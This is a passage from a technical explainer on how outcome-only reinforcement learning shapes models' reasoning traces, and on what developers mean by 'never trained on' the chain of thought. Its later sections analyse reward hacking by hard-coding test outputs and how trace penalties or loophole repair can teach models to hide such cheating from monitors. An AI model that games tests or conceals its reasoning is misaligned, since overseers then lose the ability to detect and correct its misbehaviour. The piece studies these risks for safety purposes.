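The full version adds hints. When the model fails a problem, the program puts the right answer in the prompt and has the model generate a trace that leads to it. The program then removes the hint and trains the model on the trace as if the model had found it unaided. This roughly approximates sampling from the posterior over traces, which also depends on the answer.

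| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Supervised, answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

CommonsenseQA consists of five-way multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K of school maths problems. Without hints, STaR trained on only about 70% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 25% of the GSM8K problems, because the model never solved the rest.

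The filter checked only answers, but the traces seem to have improved too. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The raters were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the original one. Bad reasoning also passed the filter, as expected when a guess is right one time in five. For example, when asked where a small dog would bark after a squirrel ran home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and therefore the answer is "tree". Sampling more randomly produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and on addition problems the written steps eventually became meaningless.

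Phan and colleagues interpret STaR as a biased form of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between filling in hidden variables and refitting the model. The bias is that hard problems count too little when the hints fail. *Exploring the Limit of Outcome Reward for Learning Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes a stronger claim for imitation, reporting a proof that, with right-or-wrong feedback, imitating successful attempts is enough to learn the best policy when moving away from a reference model is penalised.

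### Which version of the success rate goes up

Dividing the gradient by p, the probability of a right answer, changes only the size of the step when there is a single problem, but with many problems it also changes how much each one counts. Davis and Recht show that several common algorithms with 0-or-1 rewards maximise some increasing function h of p. Each problem's gradient is then the slope of h at p multiplied by the gradient of p, so that slope is the problem's weight.

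| Method | What it maximises | Weight | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filtered imitation | log p | 1 / p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | 2 × arcsin(√p) | 1 / √(p × (1 − p)) | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The entries for filtered imitation and GRPO apply in the limit of very many attempts per problem. With 16 attempts, filtered imitation gives a problem with p = 0.01 a weight of about 15 instead of 100, because usually all 16 attempts fail and there is nothing to imitate. With one attempt per problem, as in each round of STaR, every problem has a weight of 1, as in REINFORCE.

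None of these functions removes the trace term, because each multiplies the whole gradient for a problem, including the trace and the answer, by a positive weight. In the artificial model, the average push towards A is 0.15 with REINFORCE, 0.25 with filtered imitation and 0.31 with GRPO.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. If a model is flexible enough, all of the functions have the same optimum as p, in which the model gives only right answers. They also question the usual argument for the logarithm, because maximising log p is maximum likelihood in the ordinary sense only if the problem has a single right answer, and a checker may accept many outputs.

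### The case for maximum likelihood

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the logarithm is the better objective and that developers use expected reward mainly because it is easier to estimate. They write the gradient of log p as a series:

gradient of log p = gradient of pass@1 + 1/2 × gradient of pass@2 + 1/3 × gradient of pass@3 + …

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. Reinforcement learning on expected reward keeps only the first term of the series. In the artificial model, the first term is 0.15, the first two terms sum to 0.21, the first three to 0.234, and the full series to 0.25. The later terms matter more on hard problems, where an extra attempt often determines whether there is any success at all.

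Their method, MaxRL, changes one line of the training program. Basic REINFORCE divides the summed gradients of the successful attempts by the number of attempts, N, while MaxRL divides by the number of successes, K. If a problem has 2 successes in 16 attempts, each successful trace gets a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/16. With 12 successes, each gets 1/12. Tajwar and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average for the first N terms of the series. More attempts therefore bring the objective closer to maximum likelihood, whereas for REINFORCE they only reduce the noise in the estimate.

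An image classifier produces no trace, so it can be trained with either MaxRL or exact maximum likelihood, which here is ordinary supervised training. In an experiment comparing the two, MaxRL came close to supervised training when it had enough samples per image. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 samples, because the initial success rate was so low.

Other experiments used models that generate several steps before the program checks the result. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that a small transformer that finds paths through mazes did better when trained with MaxRL using 4 attempts per maze than with RLOO using 128. The researchers also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. In 7 of 8 comparisons, the MaxRL-trained model was more likely to succeed at least once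 in many attempts than both the original model and the GRPO-trained one.

These results don't contradict Davis and Recht, who acknowledge that the choice of function may affect the course of training and that the best one depends on the task. The evidence for MaxRL comes from its inventors and covers only right-or-wrong rewards and updates on fresh attempts. A successful trace gets credit under either objective, so the evidence concerns how much credit it gets on a hard problem.

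### Using the answer's likelihood instead of a reward

The methods so far still have a program that checks answers. Tang, Wang and Munos (2025), in *Learning to chain-of-thought with Jensen's evidence lower bound*, remove it. Their model samples a trace but no answer. The program then puts the known answer after the trace and calculates its log-probability. Training raises the average of these log-probabilities, and the gradient for one sampled trace is

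log p(y | x, z) × gradient of log p(z | x) + gradient of log p(y | x, z)

The part after the plus sign is exactly the supervised update that skips the trace. The part before it is a REINFORCE term for the trace, with the log-probability of the known answer as the reward.

By Jensen's inequality, an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so this objective is a lower bound on the log of the total probability. In the artificial model, the objective is 0.5 × log 0.9 + 0.5 × log 0.3 = −0.65, while the log of the total probability is log 0.6 = −0.51. The objective's slope with respect to the trace logit is 0.25 × (log 0.9 − log 0.3) = 0.27. Tang and colleagues also tighten the bound by averaging the answer's probability over several traces before taking the logarithm. With two traces per problem, the bound rises to −0.58.

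They tested both versions on MATH, a set of competition problems, against reinforcement learning with a checker that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reinforcement learning did best on the training problems, but the version with several traces did about as well as reinforcement learning on the test problems. With a 70-billion-parameter model, that version reached 70% on the test, slightly better than reinforcement learning. The method needs a clear boundary between trace and answer, and it has trouble when an answer has many valid forms, because it raises the probability of only one.

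A program can also use the probability of the known answer, rather than its logarithm, as the reward. In the artificial model, every A then gets a reward of 0.9 and every B gets 0.3, so the average push is 0.15, the same as with a 0-or-1 reward for a sampled answer. The program replaces the random outcome with its average, which reduces noise.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the model always picks its most likely token. DeepScaleR is another set of mathematics problems with short answers.

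| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| Supervised, no trace present | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Reward of 0 or 1 | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Probability of the answer | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |

The three methods that trained on sampled traces had similar scores, with or without a checker, and did far better than supervised training. The supervised models answered immediately, so part of that gap must come from having a trace at all. When the models sampled their tokens at random, training on log-probabilities did worse than training on the other two rewards. Llama solved 34.7% of the MATH problems after training on log-probabilities, compared with 41.4% for each of the others. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the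 logarithm makes a model spread its probability over all plausible answers, because it heavily penalises a near-zero probability for the right one.

The probability reward mostly failed on proofs and other long answers, where no checker was available. The chance of reproducing a long reference answer word for word is so small that the reward is practically zero for every trace. Log-probabilities still differ between traces, and training on them gave almost exactly the same results as supervised training. But the traces nearly disappeared, with Llama's average trace on the proof problems shrinking from 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting.

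Before training, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after a longer trace, so the trace term favoured short traces. When the researchers penalised short traces or held the model closer to its original behaviour, the traces stayed longer but the model performed worse. They also tried first training the model on the answers with its own traces in the context and a mask of 0 on the trace tokens. Reinforcement learning then no longer shortened the traces, but the final results only matched those of supervised training without a trace. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues beat supervised training on long answers after training for about ten times as long with larger batches.

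## What has been observed in traces trained only through the answer?

Some models rewarded only for their final answers have developed orderly, step-by-step reasoning. Others have produced traces that make little difference to the answer, or that are long, repetitive or hard to read. These changes show that training affected the traces, but not which tokens got credit or why, because a trace can also change by chance and through parameters it shares with the answer.

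Several of the rewards in these studies include a format check, which usually tests whether the reasoning and the answer are inside the right tags. This part of the reward does not depend on the content of the trace.

### Learning to follow a chain

The clearest evidence that an outcome reward can produce reasoning comes from Ran-Milo and colleagues' chain task, in which the reward depends only on whether the last token is the right endpoint. Their proof concerns a one-layer transformer that writes one point at a time. At each step, the model may move forward or back along the chain, or jump to a distant point on either of the two chains. After such a jump, it is as likely to finish on the wrong chain as on the right one.

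A simplified calculation shows why the training data must include easy problems. Suppose the model jumps in 10% of its steps and otherwise moves forward. If it starts d steps from the end, it reaches the end without jumping with probability 0.9^d, so its success rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^d. The table shows how much the success rate rises if training reduces jumps to 9% of steps.

| Steps to the end | Success rate with 10% jumps | Success rate with 9% jumps | Gain |
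|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.955 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.674 | 0.695 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.50001 | 0.50004 | 0.00003 |

At 100 steps the model is almost certain to jump somewhere, so a slightly better model scores no better and the gradient nearly vanishes. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove more generally that if every training problem starts far from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes unless the training time grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If a fixed share of the problems are easy, a training time proportional to the square of the length is enough, and the model then also solves problems longer than any it trained on.

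The proof assumes that training follows the exact gradient instead of an estimate from samples, that it changes only one of the model's two weight matrices, and that the untrained model is already at least slightly more likely to step forward than backward. In their experiments, the researchers dropped these assumptions and trained both matrices with REINFORCE, starting from small random values. On chains of 12 points, the model gave the right answer 99.3% of the time and took the direct route 94.2% of the time. When they trained it only on problems at most four steps from the end, it solved every test problem by the direct route, including those that needed 11 steps.

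They also trained Qwen2.5 3B, an ordinary language model, on a similar task in words. Each prompt listed equations such as "x₅ = x₂ + 3" in random order, gave the value of one variable and asked for another. The list also included equations for a second set of variables that had nothing to do with the question. The prompt required reasoning and an answer in separate tags but included no advice on how to reason, and the GRPO reward depended on the answer and the format. After training on problems of 1 to 14 steps, the model solved 98.9% of them, and every correct solution mentioned only the variables it needed. Another language model examined 100 correct solutions and found that all of them first traced the equations back from the target to the known value, then calculated forward one variable at a time.

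The choice of training problems mattered here too. The next table gives results on problems that need 14 steps.

| Steps in the training problems | Right answers | Outputs in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| 1 to 9 | 80.6% | 89.4% |
| 1 to 4 | 1.2% | 7.3% |

The model trained on at most nine steps had learned a method it could extend. The model trained on at most four steps mostly failed to produce valid output, so its low score is weak evidence about whether it could follow the equations. A model trained only on 14-step problems did worse on those problems than one trained on the full range.

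These experiments don't separate the effect of crediting the trace from the effect of crediting the answer. If a chain problem starts one step from the end, the direct solution is a single token, the answer. Rewarding that token teaches the model to move forward. The same parameters control every step, so the model then also moves forward in the middle of longer problems, where the steps are part of the trace. Some of the orderly reasoning could therefore come from updates on answer tokens.

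### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known early example of a large model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base, without any prior instruction tuning for the purpose. They used rules to check the final answer and the format. They prompted the model to put its reasoning before its answer, in separate tags, and deliberately gave no further guidance on the content.

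The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when the developers took the most common answer from several attempts. Its average output grew steadily longer, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. It increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model reconsidered a step.

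The traces also became awkward to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. The reward did not depend on the language. Training might have reinforced the mixing because it sometimes helped, or the mixing might have spread by chance. It could also be left over from the base model, which was trained mainly on Chinese and English text and had no supervised stage to teach it to stick to one language. We can't tell which explanation is right from the mixed traces alone.

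There is similar uncertainty about the checking and reconsidering. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work arguing that models pick up these habits in pretraining and that reinforcement learning amplifies them. This fits how credit works, since training can reinforce only what the model writes at least occasionally. But a habit can become more common without improving the answer.

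Readable reasoning seems compatible with good results. DeepSeek's next model, R1, began with fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. An early version scored 59.0% on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. After further stages, some of which also scored the trace, the final version reached 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero. R1 had more training of several kinds, so its comparison with R1-Zero is not controlled.

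### A trillion-parameter version

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) from Renmin University of China and Ant Group repeated the approach with a trillion-parameter model. They report that simply scaling up the method often produced traces that were hard to read and full of redundant steps. In the first stage of their own training, the traces became extremely long and sometimes repeated the same reasoning. This also made the training unstable, because small numerical differences between the program that sampled the text and the program that updated the model added up.

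The researchers attribute the traces' length to the form of the loss. In the first stage, the loss summed the terms for all tokens without dividing by the attempt's length, so a long success had a larger total effect than a short one. They later divided by length to keep the traces from growing.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* attributes the growth of R1-Zero's outputs partly to dividing each output's loss by its length. The team's first stage did not use this division. Without it, a choice of length that doesn't affect the answer gets zero credit on average, so the growth in that stage must have had some other cause, such as longer attempts succeeding more often. The team also raised the maximum length step by step during this stage, which left more room for long traces.

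To shorten the traces, the team sampled several attempts per problem, kept the shortest correct one, and had the model remove parts it judged redundant. They then fine-tuned the original base model on these edited traces before continuing with reinforcement learning. According to Tang, Cao and colleagues, habits such as clear formatting and self-checking emerged without human examples. But the final model's concise style is poor evidence of what outcome rewards do, because the developers chose and edited the traces partly for length.

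### Traces that the answer hardly depends on

A trace can look like sensible reasoning but have little influence on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* separately measures whether the model's answer depends on its trace and whether another reader could get the answer from that trace.

The measure of dependence is called Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR. A program cuts the trace after k tokens, forces the model to answer at once, and records the probability p_k of the answer that the model originally gave. It compares this with the probability p_T after the full trace of T tokens:

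CIR = average over k from 1 to T of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here the distributions are two coin flips with probabilities p_k and p_T. With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 when p_k and p_T are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. If the model already gives its answer a probability of 1 after the first token, CIR is 0. If that probability stays at 0 for half the trace and then jumps to 1, CIR is 0.5.

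The other measure is Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). A program deletes the answer from the trace and gives the rest to a different model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A trace can score 1 with steps missing, so a high score is weak evidence that the reasoning is complete. A low score is stronger evidence that the trace is too vague to use.

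The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection that includes geometry problems, matrix manipulation and small sudokus. A rule scored only the answer. CIR fell during training on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. Both measures increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Tasks that started with high scores tended to end with high scores, especially for SR.

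In the geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, equations and the point where two lines meet. In the matrix problems, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. The researchers suspected that the model could learn tasks like the matrix problems without reasoning in text, so they trained it again with the same settings but made it answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that wrote traces scored about 5 percentage points lower on average than the one that answered immediately, but it scored 18 points higher on tasks where at least one of the measures had ended high.

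These results fit the formula for average credit. Once the model answers just as well without the steps in its trace, the reward no longer favours those steps, and they can become vestigial. But the experiment tracked whole traces rather than the credit for individual tokens, so it doesn't show that the matrix traces lost their content this way.

As in the loan experiments, forcing an early answer tests only whether the model can reach its answer without the rest of the trace. A CIR near 0 therefore shows that the later text was unnecessary, but not that the model didn't use it.

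### Two remedies

The same researchers found that a few good examples before reinforcement learning could make a large difference. They picked eight tasks on which both measures had fallen close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, explain the solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on these explanations, without the final answers, and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer. The approximate values at the end of training are below.

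| Explanations used first | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Both measures kept rising during reinforcement learning, although the reward did not depend on the trace. An outcome reward can therefore strengthen useful reasoning if the model already produces enough of it. Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof requires a similar condition, that the untrained model is already biased towards forward steps.

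The other remedy adds a trace's CIR or SR score to the reward for the answer, and needs no outside examples. Raising one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. A model could raise its SR score just by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also checked the traces with a stricter version that first removes any restatement of the question, and the improvement remained. However, the extra rewards did not reliably help the model find the answer on tasks where it almost never succeeded.

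Only the first remedy keeps the reinforcement learning reward independent of the trace. The second bases part of the reward on the trace, which puts direct pressure on the trace. The study also tested only models of at most 7 billion parameters, mostly on puzzles. The researchers chose tasks on which the untrained model did neither very well nor very badly, and larger models might need written steps for fewer of these tasks.

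### Illegible traces

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports two seemingly conflicting findings on whether a model benefits from text that people can't follow. When the model had to answer using only the legible parts of traces, accuracy fell by 53%. But among several traces sampled for the same question, the more legible ones were no more or less likely to lead to the right answer.

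The first result suggests that the illegible text helped the model reach its answers in the traces where it appeared. The text might have held intermediate results in a form that only the model could use. However, cutting a trace leaves gaps and abrupt transitions that were rare in training, and these could lower accuracy even if the missing text was useless.

The second result is closer to how training assigns credit, because both compare attempts at the same prompt. If legible and illegible traces succeed equally often, an outcome reward does little to make the model's traces more or less readable. Both findings can be true, because a model may rely on an odd phrase once it has written it, even if a plain phrase would have worked just as well.

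This comparison is also limited because it used finished models, and illegible text may have been more helpful or more harmful earlier in training. Traces differ in many ways besides legibility, and those differences could hide a small benefit. Neither test can show how the strange wording first became common.

Training on answers can also make a model worse at following instructions about how to write its trace, such as using only lowercase letters. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) found that OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math's score for following such instructions fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning.

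### Overlong traces

Zhai and colleagues measured how much of a trace a model didn't need. They took 1,880 correct traces from four models, divided each into steps, and cut it off after each step to find the earliest point at which the model could give the right answer. They defined redundancy as the share of steps after that point. They repeated the test with GPT-4o mini answering from the shortened traces. MATH-500 is the harder of the two problem sets.

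| Model | GSM8K, own answer | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | MATH-500, own answer | MATH-500, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps on a question about the domain of log x², although the first step was enough for the answer. The later steps repeatedly derived the same result and discussed whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. In contrast, the answer to a conversion between number bases required all 45 steps. Redundancy was lower on harder problems, but even at the highest difficulty it ranged from 46% to 85%.

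The large gap for Qwen3 suggests that the opening steps often don't contain the solution. Zhai and colleagues think the model may be unusually good at reading its own style. The model may also solve many of these problems with very little written reasoning, in which case the test measures its ability as much as the content of the trace. Redundant steps can also be identified only in hindsight. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two steps in a row mentioned the same final number, they cut 68% of the words, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%.

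Zhai and colleagues also offer a proof that rewards that ignore length lead to such traces. In their model, solving a problem takes K successful moves. At each step, the policy can attempt a move, which succeeds with probability p, write something that makes no progress, or stop. It gets a reward of 1 if it has made at least K successful moves when it stops. They prove that no policy with a finite average length is optimal by taking any policy that sometimes stops too early and replacing it with one that keeps trying until it has K successes.

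The theorem is too strong as stated, because this improved policy can stop once it has K successes. It always earns the full reward and needs only K / p attempts on average. With K = 3 and p = 0.5, that is six attempts. The proof doesn't cover such policies because it assumes the number of attempts is unrelated to whether they succeeded.

The conclusion holds for a model that can't tell whether its attempts have worked. If it needs one success and each attempt has a 50% chance, it succeeds 50% of the time with one attempt, 75% with two and 99.9% with ten. Every extra attempt raises the chance a little, so if length isn't penalized, there is no best place to stop. However, steps that make no progress leave the reward unchanged, so the argument doesn't explain why a model would write 85 of them after finding the answer.

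The measurements can't fill this gap, because none of them were taken over the course of a model's training on answers alone. DeepSeek-R1 went through several kinds of training, and R1-Distill-7B learned by imitating R1's traces. The researchers argue that such imitation passes on the habit of overlong reasoning. That is plausible, but imitation would also pass on the habit if it came from something other than training on answers alone.

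In the chain task, a reward that ignores length can favour short traces, because while the model is still learning, every extra step is another chance to leave the right path. In ordinary problems, an extra step may help or harm. Suppose that checking an answer again corrects it in 2% of attempts and spoils it in 1%. Continuing then raises the success rate by 0.01, and if the model is equally likely to continue or stop, the average push towards continuing is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. If checking spoiled more answers than it corrected, the same reward would push the model to stop sooner.

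## What can it mean to say that traces were never trained on?

When developers say they never trained on a model's reasoning traces, they usually mean that the reward was computed without access to them. This trace-blind grading stops a trace from earning reward just by looking careful or well-intentioned. But the traces are still part of the training, because each update includes a term for every trace token the model sampled.

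### Four claims behind one phrase

The phrase "never trained on" could stand for at least four claims.

| Claim | Is it true of reinforcement learning with trace-blind grading? |
|---|---|
| Nothing that computed the reward had the trace as input | Yes, by definition |
| No supervised training used example traces | That depends on the other stages of training |
| No update included a term for a trace token | No |
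| Training left the traces as they were | No, except in special cases |

Suppose a developer trains a model on the pizza problem with a trace-blind checker, one that receives only the final number. Knowing this doesn't tell us whether the developer fine-tuned the model on written solutions beforehand. Even with a trace-blind checker, the update includes the trace's tokens, and on average it favours traces that more often lead to 48.

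Under GRPO, training can leave the traces unchanged if every attempt gets the same reward, but then the model wouldn't learn anything about the answer either.

Other kinds of training make different combinations of these claims true. Supervised training that leaves the trace out of the loss can still change later traces, because the same parameters produce both traces and answers. A developer who fine-tunes a model on its own successful attempts may select them by checking only the answers, but most of the text the model then trains on is traces.

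Even the claim about the reward is ambiguous. A format check uses the tags around the trace, a length penalty uses its token count, and a penalty for drifting from a reference model uses the tokens' probabilities. Each makes the reward depend on the trace without judging what it means. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies, institutes and universities, counts training for shorter traces as direct supervision. A developer who used a strong length penalty could still truthfully say that no grader had read the traces.

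### What developers have written

In the gpt-oss model card of August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had decided "not to put any direct optimization pressure on the CoT" (chain of thought) of either model. The word "direct" limits this claim to how the reward was computed, so reinforcement learning could still have changed the traces by rewarding the answers. OpenAI does not claim that the traces stayed the same. Elsewhere in the card, it describes its reinforcement learning as a procedure that "teaches the models how to reason and solve problems using CoT".

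The card is less clear about example traces. OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach the gpt-oss models to refuse harmful requests. As OpenAI has described that method elsewhere, one stage is supervised fine-tuning on traces that recall written safety rules and apply them to a request. The card does not explain how OpenAI applied the method here. If OpenAI included this stage, it directly trained the models to produce the tokens in selected traces. OpenAI may not have counted this as training on traces, since the card's stated concern is training a model not to have "bad thoughts".

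The verb "decided" also matters. It reports an intention, and a training program with a mistake in it may do something else.

Anthropic made a narrower statement in February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with visible thinking. It said it had not applied its usual character training, which shapes a model's personality and tone, to the thinking. That leaves open whether any other reward depended on the thinking or whether the model had learned from example traces.

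Korbak and colleagues write, more exactly, that traces in reinforcement learning are usually "not directly supervised but are optimized indirectly" by helping the model reach an answer that earns a high reward. They say training treats traces largely like activations, the numbers a network computes internally between its input and its output. The comparison fits the reward, since the grader receives neither traces nor activations, but it fits the update less well, because the update has a term for the log-probability of each trace token and no such term for an activation.

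OpenAI is equally open about traces changing in more recent documents. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it writes that through training, its reasoning models "learn to refine their thinking process", try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

In late September 2026, after a series of security incidents involving its agents, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low, and the document gives initial guidelines for what one should contain. One guideline, as paraphrased in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This recommends trace-blind grading, but in that wording it covers only automated graders, not human raters. The guidelines apply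 only to reinforcement learning, so they don't address example traces in supervised training. The recommendation also sets a standard for training runs and doesn't report whether past runs met it.

### What trace-blind grading achieves

Suppose a model working on a programming task finds that it can pass the tests by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. In half of its attempts, the trace includes the sentence "I'll just hard-code the outputs", and in the other half the model hard-codes them without saying so. The code is identical in both cases, so it passes the tests equally often.

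When the grader doesn't receive the trace, the success rate is the same with or without the sentence, so the average push on the sentence is 0. If the grader also receives the trace and takes off half a point when it finds the sentence, the average push against the sentence is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, while the push against the hard-coding is still 0. On average, the model therefore learns to mention the hard-coding less often without learning to use it less.

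In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI cites its research finding that models could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving if training directly penalised "bad thoughts" in their traces. This is the main reason developers care about the distinction. Many of them use traces to look for misbehaviour, and Korbak and colleagues point out that a trace may contain things that the reward discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. Penalising the trace removes some of the reason to expect this.

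Under trace-blind grading, a trace earns nothing for looking good except through its effect on the answer. Korbak and colleagues make a slightly stronger claim, that pure outcome-based training puts no pressure on the reasoning except to help reach a correct answer. That is true of the average credit in the basic policy gradient. In actual runs, however, dividing by length can favour long or short traces, limits on update size can amplify old habits, and useless wording can spread by chance. The narrower claim is still valuable because none of these effects rewards a trace for appearing harmless, which is the pressure that most concerns people who read traces for signs of misbehaviour.

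DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, was rewarded partly for the trace itself. The reward for its predecessor, R1-Zero, came from the answer and the format. For R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward for language consistency, which is the share of words in the trace that are in the intended language. If a 1,000-word trace for an English question contains 50 Chinese words, this reward is 0.95, compared with 1 for a trace entirely in English. When the model is equally likely to write either trace, and both lead to the right answer equally often, the average push towards English is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. Guo and colleagues reported that the added reward made the traces more readable but slightly lowered performance.

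In a later stage of training, DeepSeek also scored R1's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness score depended only on the final summary for the user, but the harmlessness score covered the entire response, including the reasoning. Because of this scoring and the example traces used at the start of training, none of the four claims in the table holds for R1. A harmless-looking trace from R1 is therefore weaker evidence about what the model would write without such pressure on its reasoning.

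### Pressure through the answer

Developers train models to be polite, to refuse dangerous requests and to write clearly. They often score these qualities with another model rather than a simple check for a number such as 48. Even if this grader receives only the answer, its scores can change the trace in two ways.

One way training can affect traces is through ordinary credit assignment. Suppose a user asks for dangerous instructions, and a grader gives 1 if the answer leaves them out and 0 if it includes them. The instructions appear in 30% of answers when the trace contains a draft of them and in 10% when it doesn't. The success rates are therefore 0.7 and 0.9, which gives an average push of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 against drafting. Training makes the model less likely to write down material that a monitor might look for, even though the grader never received a trace.

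The other way is through shared parameters. Korbak and colleagues warn that training answers to look good to a preference model (a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer) may also affect the traces, because the same weights help produce both. This can happen even if the change in the trace doesn't improve the answer. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that reinforcement learning on outputs has also changed traces.

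A model's behaviour can also blur the boundary between trace and answer. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the two and sometimes do their thinking in the output. When they do, a grader that scores only outputs also scores some of the reasoning. Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models reveal considerably less of their reasoning in their traces than OpenAI's do, largely because of training. He suspects that training did this mostly through effects like this one, rather than through graders that received traces by mistake. He doesn't support these guesses with a controlled comparison.

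### Pressure through people and tasks

A grader that sees only answers can also be influenced by traces if it was trained on ratings from people who read them. Suppose human raters see both the trace and the answer, and tend to give lower ratings when the trace expresses doubt. Suppose also that answers following doubtful traces use the word "probably" more often. If a developer trains a reward model on these ratings but shows it only the answers, the model can learn to give lower scores to answers containing "probably". Reinforcement learning with this reward model is trace-blind, but it discourages "probably" in the answer and therefore any doubt in the trace that makes the word more likely. Korbak and colleagues list this route as a possibility but don't measure how large the effect is.

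They also describe a route through the training tasks. Tasks often have loopholes, such as tests that a model can pass by hard-coding outputs. A natural way to find these loopholes is to search the traces for sentences where the model describes what it is doing. Developers then repair the affected tasks before the next run.

Suppose there are 100 loopholes, and the model openly describes how it exploits 50 of them but doesn't mention the other 50. The developers find and repair 90% of the first group but only 10% of the second. That leaves 50 loopholes, 45 of which the traces didn't mention. The next model can earn reward by cheating without comment in those 45 cases, but in only 5 where cheating tends to come with an open description. No grader saw the traces in any run, and the selection came from people deciding which tasks to repair. Korbak and colleagues call this a possible "evolutionary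 pressure" across training runs.

Leaving the loopholes in place would be a poor alternative, because training would then reward the model for cheating whenever it found one. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend cleaning up training data using AI agents and manual review, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the tests. Whether this puts selection pressure on traces depends on how the reviewers find the exploits. If they look only at the code and the test results, it makes no difference whether the trace mentions the exploit.

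Developers can also select between whole models. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if traces become less useful for monitoring during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor, such as another model, can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If a developer discards a version with a low score, the traces have influenced which model reaches the public, even though they were never used in a reward. This selection is meant to favour informative traces, but over many rounds it could also favour models that happen to do well on the test without being more open in general.

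### Traces inherited from earlier models

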